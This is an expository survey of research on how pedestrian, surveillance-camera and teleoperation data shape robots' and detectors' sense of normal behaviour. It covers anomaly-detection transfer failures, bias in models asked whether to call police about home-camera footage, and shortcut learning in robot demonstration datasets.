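ACME is less useful for this than one would expect from its hours of recordings. At three of its sites, which supply over a third of the robot recordings, a person walked along holding the suitcase robot. Marpally and colleagues report that pedestrians at the two Japanese sites in this group reacted mainly to the person. ACME has no other sites in Japan, so it can't show how people there react to a robot moving on its own.

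An early experiment found that people avoid a robot differently from how they avoid another person. Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016), in *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, had seven volunteers walk across a gymnasium while a robot crossed their path at 1.4 metres per second, about walking pace, without ever adjusting its course. In 29% of 243 trials, the walker was on course to pass first but gave way, and no walker who was on course to pass second went first instead. But when two people cross, they usually keep the order in which they were going to pass.

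The study had only seven volunteers, so the exact percentage means little. The robot's behaviour may also matter more than the fact that it is a machine. The same group later programmed a robot to avoid people as a person would. Walkers then treated it much as they treat other people, according to *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* (2025).

The broadest evidence comes from four datasets recorded in public places in Switzerland, the United States and South Korea. Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados (2026) used them in *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* to compare how people move around robots and around other pedestrians. They found almost no difference in how sharply people turned or changed speed, though they had expected sharper changes around robots. In the dataset with the faster-moving robot,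 however, people left about 0.23 metres more room around it than around other pedestrians in less crowded conditions, and about 0.05 metres more in denser crowds. The extra room increased with the robot's speed. Around a mostly stationary robot, the differences were small and inconsistent.

Footage of pedestrians meeting each other is therefore a reasonable guide to how sharply they turn or slow down near a robot, but it understates how much room they want when the robot is moving fast. But the robot in the study's main dataset was a mobility vehicle with a rider, and people may be more wary or more curious around a machine without one.

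Averages also hide differences in how people react to robots. Agrawal and colleagues filmed the same two outdoor places in Germany with no robot, with a stationary robot and with a moving one. Depending on the robot, 26–34% of people avoided it and about 2–8% approached it, while the remaining two-thirds or so walked past without noticeably changing course. A four-legged robot attracted the most people and an industrial platform the fewest. The true share of curious people may be higher, because the team removed the paths of anyone who lingered or circled. Only 260 of the dataset's 18,669 paths come from the moving-robot condition.

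Stratton and colleagues' experiment suggests that people don't always give way to robots. They had 80 people, two at a time, build block towers at tables in a 3.5-metre square while a robot moved between the same tables at up to 0.3 metres per second. The team scored how much each party did to avoid an impending collision, with a negative score for moving further into it. In Michigan, the robot scored 0.03 and the people −0.04. In Toulouse, the robot scored 0.18 and the people 0.02. A predictor that assumes people and robots share the effort equally had an average error of 1.51 metres in Michigan and 0.95 metres in Toulouse.

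The two robots behaved very differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the gymnasium experiment. One crossed at walking pace and never yielded, while the other moved slowly and usually tried to keep clear of people. People may have learned within minutes that they could ignore the slower robot. Size may matter too, since the robot in Toulouse weighed about nine times as much as the one in Michigan. Stratton and colleagues can't separate this from other differences between the sites.

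One of their predictors was trained on part of UCY, which contains no robots. Its average error was 1.20 metres in Michigan and 1.09 in Toulouse, slightly worse than assuming that everyone keeps walking in a straight line at the same speed (1.15 and 0.93). Yet people moved more smoothly around the robot when it used this predictor, which also received the most positive comments. In pilot tests, people preferred it to a version trained on JRDB. Having a robot in the recordings evidently isn't enough to make a predictor work better around people, especially if the robot mostly stands still, as it does in JRDB.

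Even recordings of people reacting to a moving robot may not apply to the next version of its software. The Bi3 dataset comes from the same experiment. Stratton and colleagues show a session in which the people and the robot had the same sequence of destinations under five different predictors, but took substantially different paths each time. A company that retrains its robot on recordings of how people respond to it may therefore change those responses.

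## Surveillance cameras: what counts as normal and what counts as suspicious

Recordings of pedestrians can teach a robot how people usually walk. Surveillance systems use similar footage to detect unusual behaviour, which their makers often advertise as detecting suspicious behaviour. Some systems learn what is normal from a camera's own recordings, and these tend to learn what the place looks like. Others rely on a general model trained on other material, which applies norms from elsewhere.

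### Learning normal from one camera

Video anomaly detection means finding moments in a video that differ from what people would expect there. In the classic approach, engineers train a model only on footage in which nothing unusual happens, so they don't have to collect examples of every possible crime or accident. The model then flags anything very different from that footage.

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested a deliberately plain detector of this kind. An image encoder, which is a network already trained on other pictures, turns each frame into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. For a new frame $x$, the detector finds the five most similar frames $n_1,\dots,n_5$ in the normal footage and computes a score:

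$$s(x)=1-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos\big(e(x),e(n_i)\big)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of numbers for frame $x$. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A frame that exactly matches five training frames therefore scores 0, and an unfamiliar frame scores higher.

"Normal" means whatever one camera recorded for the training footage. Two of the standard datasets, UCSD Ped1 and Ped2, show pedestrian walkways, and the abnormal events are mostly bicycles and other vehicles. In CUHK Avenue, filmed on a campus, they include throwing things, walking the wrong way and "hanging around", according to *Forward Consistency Learning with Gated Context Aggregation for Video Anomaly Detection* (2026). Few of these events are dangerous, and cycling would be normal on a nearby road. The training footage at best records a descriptive norm (what people usually do)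 for one path, so reading "abnormal" as "suspicious" turns it into an injunctive norm (what people should do).

### Testing the detector on another camera

Researchers usually train and test these detectors on footage from the same dataset. A company that installs cameras in a new building can't rely on such results, so Rashidi also trained detectors on each dataset and tested them on the others.

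The measure was AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|A|\,|N|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{n\in N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[s_a>s_n]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_a=s_n]\Big)$$

$A$ is the set of abnormal frames and $N$ is the set of normal ones. Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so ties count as half. Suppose two abnormal frames score 0.9 and 0.4, and two normal frames score 0.5 and 0.2. The abnormal frame has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score normal frames higher than abnormal ones.

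The audit used Ped1, Ped2, Avenue and ShanghaiTech, a larger dataset with 13 campus scenes. It also used four encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. That makes 64 combinations of encoder, training set and test set, of which 16 use the same dataset for training and testing. The average AUC was 0.704 in those 16 and 0.499, which is chance, in the other 48. Averaging Rashidi's results over the four encoders gives this table:

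| Trained on | Tested on Ped1 | Ped2 | Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ped1 | 0.658 | 0.606 | 0.476 | 0.407 |
| Ped2 | 0.461 | 0.845 | 0.449 | 0.384 |
| Avenue | 0.507 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.480 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.560 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.695 |

Even when trained and tested on the same dataset, the detector did well only on Ped2. Without Ped2, its average score in these tests would be about 0.66, far below the 0.85 or more that papers in this field often report. Ped2 is also an odd test of surveillance, because 82% of its test frames count as abnormal.

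ShanghaiTech was the best outside source of training footage for both Ped1 and Avenue, perhaps because its 13 scenes vary more than a single walkway does. But the detector still wasn't useful, with AUCs of only 0.560 on Ped1 and 0.539 on Avenue.

Rashidi also calculated how many false alarms a guard would get if the detector had to catch 90% of abnormal frames. The median over all 64 combinations was 31,931 an hour. At 10 frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames, so the detector would flag about 89% of ordinary ones. Flagging 90% of frames at random would also catch 90% of abnormal frames, with 32,400 false alarms an hour. When the training and test footage came from the same dataset, the median was 26,406, or 73% of frames.

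These are counts of frames, and a real product would merge neighbouring flagged frames into one alarm, but that wouldn't help much here because the alarm would cover most frames and hardly ever stop. A company could also accept missing more events in return for fewer false alarms. On the other hand, the calculation sets the alarm threshold separately for each test, which requires knowing which frames are abnormal, and an installer at a new site wouldn't know that.

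### Learning the place instead of the behaviour

DINOv2 had the highest average AUC on familiar footage (0.725) and the lowest on unfamiliar footage (0.490). Rashidi's explanation is that encoders that capture fine detail also capture more of what is specific to a scene. The detector compares whole frames, and most of each frame is paving, walls and trees. When the camera changes, differences in the background can outweigh the small difference a bicycle makes.

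The fall to 0.5 means that abnormal frames no longer tended to score higher than normal ones. A new background that raised every score by the same amount would not have this effect, because the order of the frames would stay the same. In ShanghaiTech, the fall may be partly because the test pools many scenes. If the scenes with few abnormal events look least like the training walkway, their normal frames will get the highest scores, and the AUC can fall below 0.5.

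The explanation is plausible, but the audit is weak evidence that better encoders transfer worse. All four encoders fell to about chance on unfamiliar footage, with average AUCs between 0.490 and 0.511, so the one that started highest fell furthest. Individual combinations varied much more, from 0.340 to 0.714, and the best result, from ShanghaiTech to Ped2, also came from DINOv2.

The detector's simplicity is a bigger limitation. It processes one frame at a time, so it can distinguish running from walking only by posture, and it has no separate step for finding people. The datasets date from 2010 to 2018, and they label different events as abnormal. On three of the datasets, Rashidi also tried a second scoring method, which fits one bell-shaped distribution to all the normal frames. The result was nearly the same, with the score falling from 0.704 to 0.497, but both methods used the same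 encoders.

More elaborate detectors have the same problem. *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained on videos labelled normal or abnormal. Its AUC was 0.561 when it was trained on ShanghaiTech and tested on UCF-Crime, a collection of web videos of crimes and accidents, and 0.559 in the other direction. It still beat every other method in the comparison. Some of the loss probably comes from the change of subject, since learning to flag cyclists on a campus doesn't prepare a detector to recognise a burglary.

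In *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of whether detectors learn places. They divided ShanghaiTech so that six scenes appeared in training only with normal behaviour and four only with abnormal behaviour. The trained detector's AUC was 0.946 on three other scenes, but fell to 0.164 on the ten training scenes when the normal and abnormal roles were reversed. The detector had learned to associate particular places with abnormal behaviour, so when shown one normal and one abnormal example, it ranked them the wrong way round about five times out of six.

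The team deliberately made the training set misleading, but web collections can mislead in the same way. UCF-Crime might have a video of a van exploding at a petrol station and none of a van filling up there. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues took still frames from crime videos in the training set and used a video generator to continue them harmlessly, for example with people walking through a room where an assault had happened. The detector PEL flagged 0.5% of normal footage in the ordinary test but 56% of these clips. Another detector, UR-DMU, went from 1.1% to 18%. Some of the increase may be due to the video being artificial rather than to the scenes. When the training labels also marked exactly when each crime began and ended, UR-DMU's rate on the generated clips fell to 13.6%. With a stricter alarm threshold, it fell from 17.1% to zero.

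### Telling the detector what to look for

Many detectors published in 2026 don't learn from local footage. Instead, they ask a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, whether something abnormal is happening. These detectors have no old background to compare the new one with, and they do much better.

Two of these detectors were tested on datasets from the audit. *Geometry-Aware Semantic Reasoning for Training Free Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.970 on ShanghaiTech and 0.988 on Ped2, where Rashidi's detectors averaged 0.424 and 0.576 when trained elsewhere. *No Need For Real Anomaly* (2026) reports 0.853 on ShanghaiTech for a detector trained without anomaly-detection footage, and presents this as better than earlier methods of its kind. But the first paper lists 0.946 for an older method, so the two papers probably tested differently. The underlying models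 may also have seen these old public datasets in training.

In *PARSEE-VAD*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested another detector on four datasets that the audit didn't use. The detector prompts the language model Qwen3.5-9B with nine frames to classify the current event as normal or abnormal. The score is the difference in strength between the two possible answers, averaged over both orders of presenting them. When the event seems abnormal and something is visibly changing, further prompts check for physical struggles and damage to property. The AUC was 0.851 on UCF-Crime, 0.930 and 0.906 on two other sets of real footage, and 0.702 on UBnormal, which is animated.

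Most of that performance came from the first question. On UCF-Crime, the question alone gave 0.849, while asking the model for a score from 0 to 100 gave 0.801. More specific descriptions helped more in *Beyond Hazard Resemblance* (2026). Its fuller method, which included describing the events to look for, raised the AUC by 0.056 on UCF-Crime and 0.071 on UBnormal compared with asking the same model directly.

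A detector with a much better AUC on a benchmark can still raise far more false alarms than a guard could check. If the scores of normal and abnormal frames followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 would have to flag about 43% of normal frames to catch 90% of abnormal ones. At 10 frames a second, that is roughly 15,000 false alarms an hour. With an AUC of 0.97, it would be about 3,000. Real scores don't follow such neat curves, so these figures are only illustrative.

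The wording of the prompt also determines whose idea of normal the detector applies. *MoG-VLM* (2026) prompts its model to look for anything that deviates "from typical video footage", without mentioning the place. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) instructs the model to "apply your own knowledge of what constitutes deviant behavior". *NOVA* (2026) has a language model write descriptions of normal footage, with a preference for static actions. A busy street market might therefore count as less normal than an empty corridor.

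Engineers can spell out the rules instead, but the rules then reflect their writers' idea of what is normal. For *SmartHome-Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,203 home-camera videos from YouTube and asked several models whether each was abnormal. With a simple prompt, versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 were right 57–71% of the time. Adding definitions and step-by-step instructions raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 57% to 74% but barely changed Claude's. In one example, a model called a cat alone outdoors normal, and the team counted this as an error because their rules treat an unattended pet as a risk. Alerts based on that rule would be a nuisance in Britain, where many cats come and go as they please.

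Some detectors also largely ignore the user's definition of abnormal, a problem that Song and Lee (2026) call definition blindness in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*. They examined LaGoVAD, which lets users specify which events count as abnormal. It scored an AUC of 0.859 on one dataset in a standard test of this ability, but part of the model that never receives the user's definition scored 0.847. The test mostly compares abnormal events with ordinary footage, so a detector can score well by flagging everything dramatic. When Song and Lee compared the requested events only with other abnormal ones, LaGoVAD scored 0.49–0.55 on three datasets. Their own method, which scores each definition relative to competing ones, reached 0.62–0.88.

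A possible compromise is to derive written rules from local footage. *Cerberus* (2025) presents a system in which one model describes normal clips from a camera and another turns the descriptions into rules for that scene. The rules keep the local norm but leave out much of the background. People may be following the rules by walking on the pavement while someone lies unconscious in the road, so the system also compares each scene with descriptions of possible abnormal events.

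### Thefts that aren't visible in the video

All these scores depend on the labels being right. Liu and colleagues had new annotators relabel the abnormal test videos in UCF-Crime and two other collections. The annotators judged at least 30% of the UCF-Crime videos originally labelled stealing, shoplifting or burglary to be normal.

Their explanation is that these crimes depend on facts outside the picture. Someone who takes a T-shirt from a rail and walks away may be a thief or a member of staff, and the camera records the same movements either way. The original labels may still be correct, since whoever posted a video may have known what happened. But a model can only connect a label with something visible, so if the theft itself isn't visible, the model may learn to associate theft with cramped shops or a certain style of clothing.

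The annotators also disagreed about timing. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.51 for UCF-Crime and 0.64–0.68 for the other two datasets. Annotators mostly agreed on when an event began, but less on when it ended. In UCF-Crime, the median spread was half a second for start times and almost six seconds for end times. Some annotators marked the end at the last blow, while others included the aftermath.

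Liu and colleagues suggest scoring each detector against every annotator's labels and averaging the results. This changed the ranking of detectors on UCF-Crime, but averaging doesn't supply the missing facts. Zhao and colleagues gave a separate label, "vague abnormal", to home videos that annotators couldn't agree on because the footage showed too little context, which seems a sensible way to record doubt. But they counted these videos as abnormal when scoring the models, so a model that called one normal was marked wrong.

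### Asking whether to call the police

In a home security system, a judgement about what is suspicious can lead directly to action. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, studied 928 videos from Amazon's Ring cameras, recorded around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. They gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each video and told them that the frames showed an unfamiliar person near someone's home. In separate prompts, they asked whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called. Each model answered each question three times per video.

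Paid annotators had identified a theft or break-in in 39% of the videos. The rest showed people waiting at the door, leaving or talking to a resident. The models almost never said that a crime was happening, but they often recommended calling the police:

| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said a crime was happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Recommended the police, all videos | 20% | 46% | 44% |
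| Recommended the police, no crime in the video | 12% | 39% | 43% |

These figures leave out GPT-4's refusals, which made up about 80% of its responses to the police question.

Jain and colleagues use the term "norm inconsistency" for cases where a model applies different norms in similar situations or makes a judgement that doesn't fit its own account of the facts. In one video, a person waits at a door looking at some papers. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening but recommended calling the police because the person might be stealing mail.

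The two answers don't always conflict. A resident might reasonably call the police about someone trying car doors before anything is stolen, and Gemini mostly gave ambiguous answers about crime instead of denying it. Claude's results are harder to defend. In neighbourhoods where most residents weren't white, it recommended calling the police for 45.4% of videos that showed a crime and 45.1% of those that didn't, so its advice there barely depended on whether a crime was visible.

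The models also differed from each other on the police question. Claude's type of answer differed from Gemini's for 65% of videos and from GPT-4's for 77%. A household's chance of a police visit would depend heavily on which model its camera company chose.

### The role of the neighbourhood

Jain and colleagues matched each video's location with census data, which the models never received. They estimated how each factor was related to the chance that a model would recommend calling the police, holding constant the activity, the time of day, the person's gender and skin tone, and other features of the neighbourhood. GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often where more residents were white. The estimated chance was about 19 percentage points lower for GPT-4 and 9 points lower for Gemini in a neighbourhood that is 80% white than in one that is 20% white. The estimate for Claude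 was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

The raw rates are less consistent. In videos that showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in majority-white areas (64.7%) than elsewhere (51.8%). In videos without a crime, no model's rates differed significantly between the two. The GPT-4 estimate uses only the 257 videos for which the model gave an answer. GPT-4 refused more often in neighbourhoods with fewer white residents, so the remaining sample may be skewed. The result is good evidence that something connected with neighbourhoods affected the answers, but it tells us little about the size or even the direction of the effect in a particular case.

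The models must have responded to something visible, such as houses, gardens, parked cars or uniforms. GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers and high-visibility vests more often in majority-white areas, while Gemini used the phrase "casing the property" more often in other areas. Delivery workers may have appeared more often in videos from some areas, and the analysis didn't control for clothing. Skin tone had little effect on GPT-4 or Claude, and Gemini was slightly less likely to recommend calling the police for people with darker skin. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers had worked on skin-tone bias, which is easy to anticipate, but missed the neighbourhood effect.

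Darkness mattered more than any of this, with a night-time recording raising the chance of recommending a call to the police by 33 to 48 percentage points. All the measured factors together explained only 10–37% of the variation in the answers. Jain and colleagues call the rest of the variation arbitrary, though some of it could have good reasons, such as a tool in someone's hand.

The models learned what is normal from their general training, not from these cameras. That training includes the kind of web material in which *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) found some ethnic groups disproportionately linked with crime. The videos are also a selected sample, because residents chose to post them on Ring's Neighbors app, where most posts concern crime and safety. Even the harmless visitors had seemed worth posting to somebody. The models might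 recommend calling the police less often for the visitors on an ordinary day, but far more of those visits are harmless, so even a much lower rate could produce more false calls than correct ones.

### What newer models do

The three models are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with current ones. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, though it used written transcripts of invented emergency calls instead of video. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the urgency of each call on a five-level scale. Each call had two versions that differed only in a detail about someone's religious appearance, gender or race.

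The detail shifted the rating by an average of only 0.015 levels for violence in progress, but by 0.207 levels for ambiguous calls, such as one about a person loitering. Most of the harmless Ring videos are similarly ambiguous. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the urgency of a call about an abandoned bag in the subway by 0.39 levels in English, but lowered the urgency of a call about a man standing near a monument by 0.23. Much of the second result came from Claude, which lowered its rating by 1.67 levels. When a caller reported being followed, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the urgency by 0.22 levels.

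These results don't fit a simple theory that models exaggerate stereotypes. Developers may have trained some models to discount such details, and overcorrection is also a problem if it delays help for a caller who needs it. The study used only five scenarios for each type of detail, too few to show how common either error would be in real calls.

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested whether vision-language models make judgements about people that a photograph can't support. The researchers showed eight models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked about matters such as job suitability, illness and whether the person was a threat. For many questions, the right response was "Cannot tell" because the answer can't be determined from a face. GPT-5.2 gave a different answer to 7% of these questions, and Llama 3.2 Vision did so for 99%.

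Llama made unfounded judgements about nearly everyone on these questions, so the rate at which it did so also differed least between demographic groups. A company that checked only this difference would have rated Llama the best of the eight models, even though it had the largest gap between groups in how often it gave unfavourable answers, at 6.2 percentage points. For a security camera, a model's ability to decline to judge matters at least as much as equal treatment of groups.

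Current systems also misreport what is in a video. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four of them on 27 published recordings from British police body-worn cameras. The best system overall attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker, and 13.6% of the events it reported were not supported by the recordings. News outlets had published 24 of the recordings, so severe and disputed incidents are over-represented, and the error rates may not apply to routine patrols. Models have trouble with context even when they don't have to interpret images. In *SmartBench* (2026), which uses written records of smart-home devices, GPT-5 scored 79% at detecting faults that are abnormal in any circumstances, but 57% when the answer depended on the situation.

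### From fixed cameras to robots and cars

The audit's numbers don't apply to a moving machine, because the audited detectors compare each frame with one camera's usual view, and a robot's view changes as it moves. But a robot can still learn a place instead of a behaviour, as the driving planners apparently did when they memorized particular streets. A robot whose monitor was trained in one warehouse might treat everything in the next warehouse as abnormal.

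A guard can ignore a false alarm, but a robot that stops or backs away at each one immediately affects the people around it. If it wrongly flagged 1% of frames at 10 frames a second, it would stop about every ten seconds. Engineers could require several flagged frames in a row, but the robot would then respond more slowly. They would also have to watch for a weakness that Wang and colleagues report in PARSEE-VAD: it lowers the score of dangers that involve little movement. A person already lying on the ground doesn't count as a visible change under its questions, but a home robot should probably call for help for that person.

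Theft is as ambiguous for a robot in a shop as it is for a fixed camera, since the robot has no better way to identify staff. Unlike the camera, it could move for a better view or ask. But approaching someone to find out whether they are stealing is a kind of accusation, and an innocent customer would notice it.

The police study matters most for machines that report people. Jain and colleagues give the example of Astro, a small home robot that Amazon has marketed as able to detect and report break-ins. The study matters much less for a car predicting whether a pedestrian will cross, because the car doesn't need to decide whether the pedestrian looks suspicious. The models in the study only answered questions about still frames, so it is unknown whether a robot built on a similar model would follow people more closely in some neighbourhoods than in others. A developer could check this fairly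 easily by asking the robot's model what is happening in the robot's recordings, comparing the answers with what the robot did, and seeing whether the mismatches cluster in certain places.

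## Robots taught by remote control

Teleoperators steer a robot through a task so that a policy can copy them, whereas people in surveillance footage aren't trying to teach anything. A project that uses teleoperation has far more control over its data, because it chooses the operators, the tasks and the rules. But the recordings show how people operate one kind of robot under those rules, which may differ a lot from how they would do the task by hand. Video from worn cameras is a cheaper way to record people doing tasks by hand.

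### What a demonstration records

An operator receives an instruction, such as "turn the knob to position 4", and moves a pair of leader arms, a handheld controller or their own hand in front of a sensor. The robot copies the movement. Many times a second, a computer saves the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the operator's command. Behaviour cloning then treats each command as the correct one for that moment.

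The commands also reflect many operator habits that the task didn't require. Operators may move quickly or hesitate, lift a mug by its handle or its rim, or swing the robot's hand aside to see what is behind it. The training objective can't separate these habits from the task, so the policy may learn them too. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, warn that meaningless pauses harm learning and that other poor habits could trap a robot in an endless loop.

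### Rules for operators

Projects try to limit such habits by telling operators how to work. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (Fortier, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) describes its instructions to operators in detail. The team used a two-armed robot to record 1,993 demonstrations on BusyBox, a 3D-printed box with buttons, sliders, switches, wires and a knob.

Operators had to be efficient, keep moving and end the recording as soon as they finished, without returning the arms to a neutral position. They had 20 seconds for most tasks and 45 for inserting a wire. Where possible, they had to keep both wrist cameras pointed at whatever mattered for the task. A script chose the starting positions of the box and its controls, because the team didn't want to rely on operators to vary them.

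Other rules specified how operators should move. To turn the knob, they nudged it with one closed gripper while the other gripper's camera filmed it. To flip a switch, they braced the box by putting the other gripper into a handle. To unplug a wire, they pulled out only the end nearer the robot.

Most people would turn a knob by gripping it, but a policy trained on these demonstrations learns that the normal way is to nudge it with a closed gripper and never to stop and think. The researchers set rules for how operators should behave (an injunctive norm), and because the operators followed them, that behaviour became the usual behaviour in the dataset (a descriptive norm). The team had a sensible reason for the rules, which was to avoid bias and unpredictable behaviour in the trained models. But a developer who later adds these recordings to a larger collection could easily mistake the behaviour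 the rules produced for the way people normally operate robots. All the operators had the same rules, so the demonstrations can't show how much the rules helped.

### Showing the robot how to recover

Asking operators for efficient demonstrations can also be a mistake. In *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared fluent demonstrations with "deliberate" ones, in which operators slowed down near contact, made small corrections and sometimes approached off-centre before recovering. For each of six tasks, they collected 100 demonstrations of each kind and tested the trained policies 15 times.

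The two hardest tasks were putting a coin into a safe and opening a lock. On these, deliberate demonstrations raised the success of π0.5, a robot model from Physical Intelligence, from 3 in 30 attempts to 11 in 30. With the team's own model, success across all six tasks rose from 40 in 90 to 51 in 90, a difference that could be due to chance. Training more heavily on the frames near contact in the fluent demonstrations, without collecting new data, gave 44 in 90.

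The team's explanation is that experts line things up within a few frames and are rarely misaligned, so their demonstrations give the policy few examples of how to correct an error. The deliberate demonstrations were also longer, and the extra data may have helped. Still, the explanation fits the theory of compounding error, and it suggests that "be efficient" is a better rule for pressing a button than for inserting a plug. In the BusyBox experiments, neither of the two models tested consistently reached even a 10% success rate at inserting a wire, although there may be other reasons for that.

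Fortier and colleagues added several hundred recovery demonstrations, which started from positions where earlier policies had got stuck. These helped most with pulling wires and turning the knob. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) let the policy run and had an operator take over when it was about to fail. They retrained the policy on the corrections and repeated the process four times, much as in DAgger. On average over eight tasks, 100 runs with corrections raised the success rate by 68.3 percentage points, compared with 32.7 for 100 more ordinary demonstrations. In one simulated task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the ordinary demonstrations lowered the success rate from 39.6% to 30.4%, while the corrections raised it to 90.0%.

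The gain is large, but this method also requires the operator to decide what counts as going wrong. An operator who takes over when the robot is about to drop a cup, but not when it bangs a cupboard door, teaches it only to be careful with cups. In the two simulated tasks, the operator contributed only this decision, because a program generated the corrective movements.

### Shortcuts in Open X-Embodiment

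Developers often pool recordings from many projects, each with its own robot, room and rules. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known such collection, has over a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) audited 27 of its datasets in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, a selection that developers have used to train several robot models.

They used image-recognition networks to turn the first camera image of each demonstration into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. The variety within dataset $D_i$ is then:

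$$S_{\text{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{u,v\sim D_i}\left[e^{-t\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\right]}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the lists for two randomly chosen demonstrations, and $t$, which the team set to 20, determines how similar two images must be to count as near-duplicates. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and rises as they differ more.

Every dataset in the collection scored far below the image collections that developers use to train vision models. Even DROID, which its makers recorded in 564 scenes across 52 buildings to increase variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The score grows exponentially with the squared distance between images, so the gap is less severe than it sounds, and the ranking of the datasets is more informative than the ratios between their scores. If every pair of images had a squared distance of 0.1, the score would be about 7, and at 0.5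 it would be about 22,000.

To measure the gaps between datasets, the team did the same calculation with $u$ and $v$ from different datasets. Most of the images show a robot at a table, so they are broadly alike, but images from different datasets are rarely close matches. On a map of the images, the datasets form separate clusters. The written instructions are more similar across datasets, since most are to pick up, place, open or close something.

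A policy can often identify from the background which dataset a scene comes from, and infer the task from that. Xing and colleagues call this shortcut learning, meaning that a policy relies on features irrelevant to the task. Some surveillance detectors similarly learn a place instead of a behaviour. In a simulator that imitates two of the datasets, Bridge and RT-1, the team told three policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from Bridge. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in RT-1.

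The audit includes a formula for how strong such a clue can be. For two datasets of equal weight that share no objects and no viewpoints, it is:

$$\bar{I}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

$\bar{I}$ measures how much the viewpoint reveals about the object, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. $C$ is the total variety of objects and viewpoints within the two datasets, in bits. With one object and one viewpoint in each, $C$ is 0 and $\bar{I}$ is 1, so the viewpoint is enough to identify the object. With four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints in each, $C$ is 8 and $\bar{I}$ falls to one-third. But the viewpoint still reveals which dataset the image came from, which rules out half of the objects. More variety within each dataset makes this clue a smaller share of the information needed to identify the object, but removing the clue requires overlap between the datasets.

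### Breaking the shortcut

Xing and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm. They paired one range of camera positions with one set of object positions, paired a second range with a second set, and then tested the policies on the opposite pairings. Three kinds of policy went from complete failure to some success when the team increased the variety within each set or moved the two sets closer together. One exception was that more varied object positions didn't help a policy that received no written instructions.

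More variety can also make performance worse. When the team increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own, one model's success on the unfamiliar pairings fell to zero, because each viewpoint now perfectly predicted the task. A project that records every task in a different kitchen could make the same mistake in an attempt to add variety.

For a test on a real arm, they trained π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint. Then they asked for an object from the wrong viewpoint:

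| Training data | Shortcut score (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| Two objects, plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object also added demonstrations, which might have helped by themselves. But the generated images raised success considerably without adding new movements, so the extra demonstrations can't be the whole explanation. In another test, digitally swapping objects between scenes also made π0 follow its instructions better.

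These fixes worked on small datasets that the team had built to contain one obvious shortcut. Xing and colleagues haven't tried them on all of Open X-Embodiment, and they don't know which shortcuts policies trained on it use. Some of those shortcuts might involve the operators. If operators work slowly in one laboratory and fast in another, a policy that recognises a laboratory by its table could also adopt its operators' pace. The audit doesn't measure this because it uses only the first image and the instruction.

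### Evening out the operators' speed

Shi and colleagues studied operators' movements directly, using AgiBot World, a collection of over a million demonstrations on a single type of robot. They found that a policy benefits from varied scenes and tasks but does worse when the speed of the operators' movements varies. A policy trained on a tenth of the data scored 0.46 out of 1 when the sample covered all tasks and scenes, but only 0.33 when it came from a tenth of the scenes.

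Differences in operators' speed cause trouble because many policies output a short sequence of actions that covers a fixed time. Suppose two operators move a slice of bread along exactly the same path. In the time that one sequence covers, the fast operator reaches the plate and the slow one gets a third of the way. The training data then pairs the same image with two very different sequences, both of them correct.

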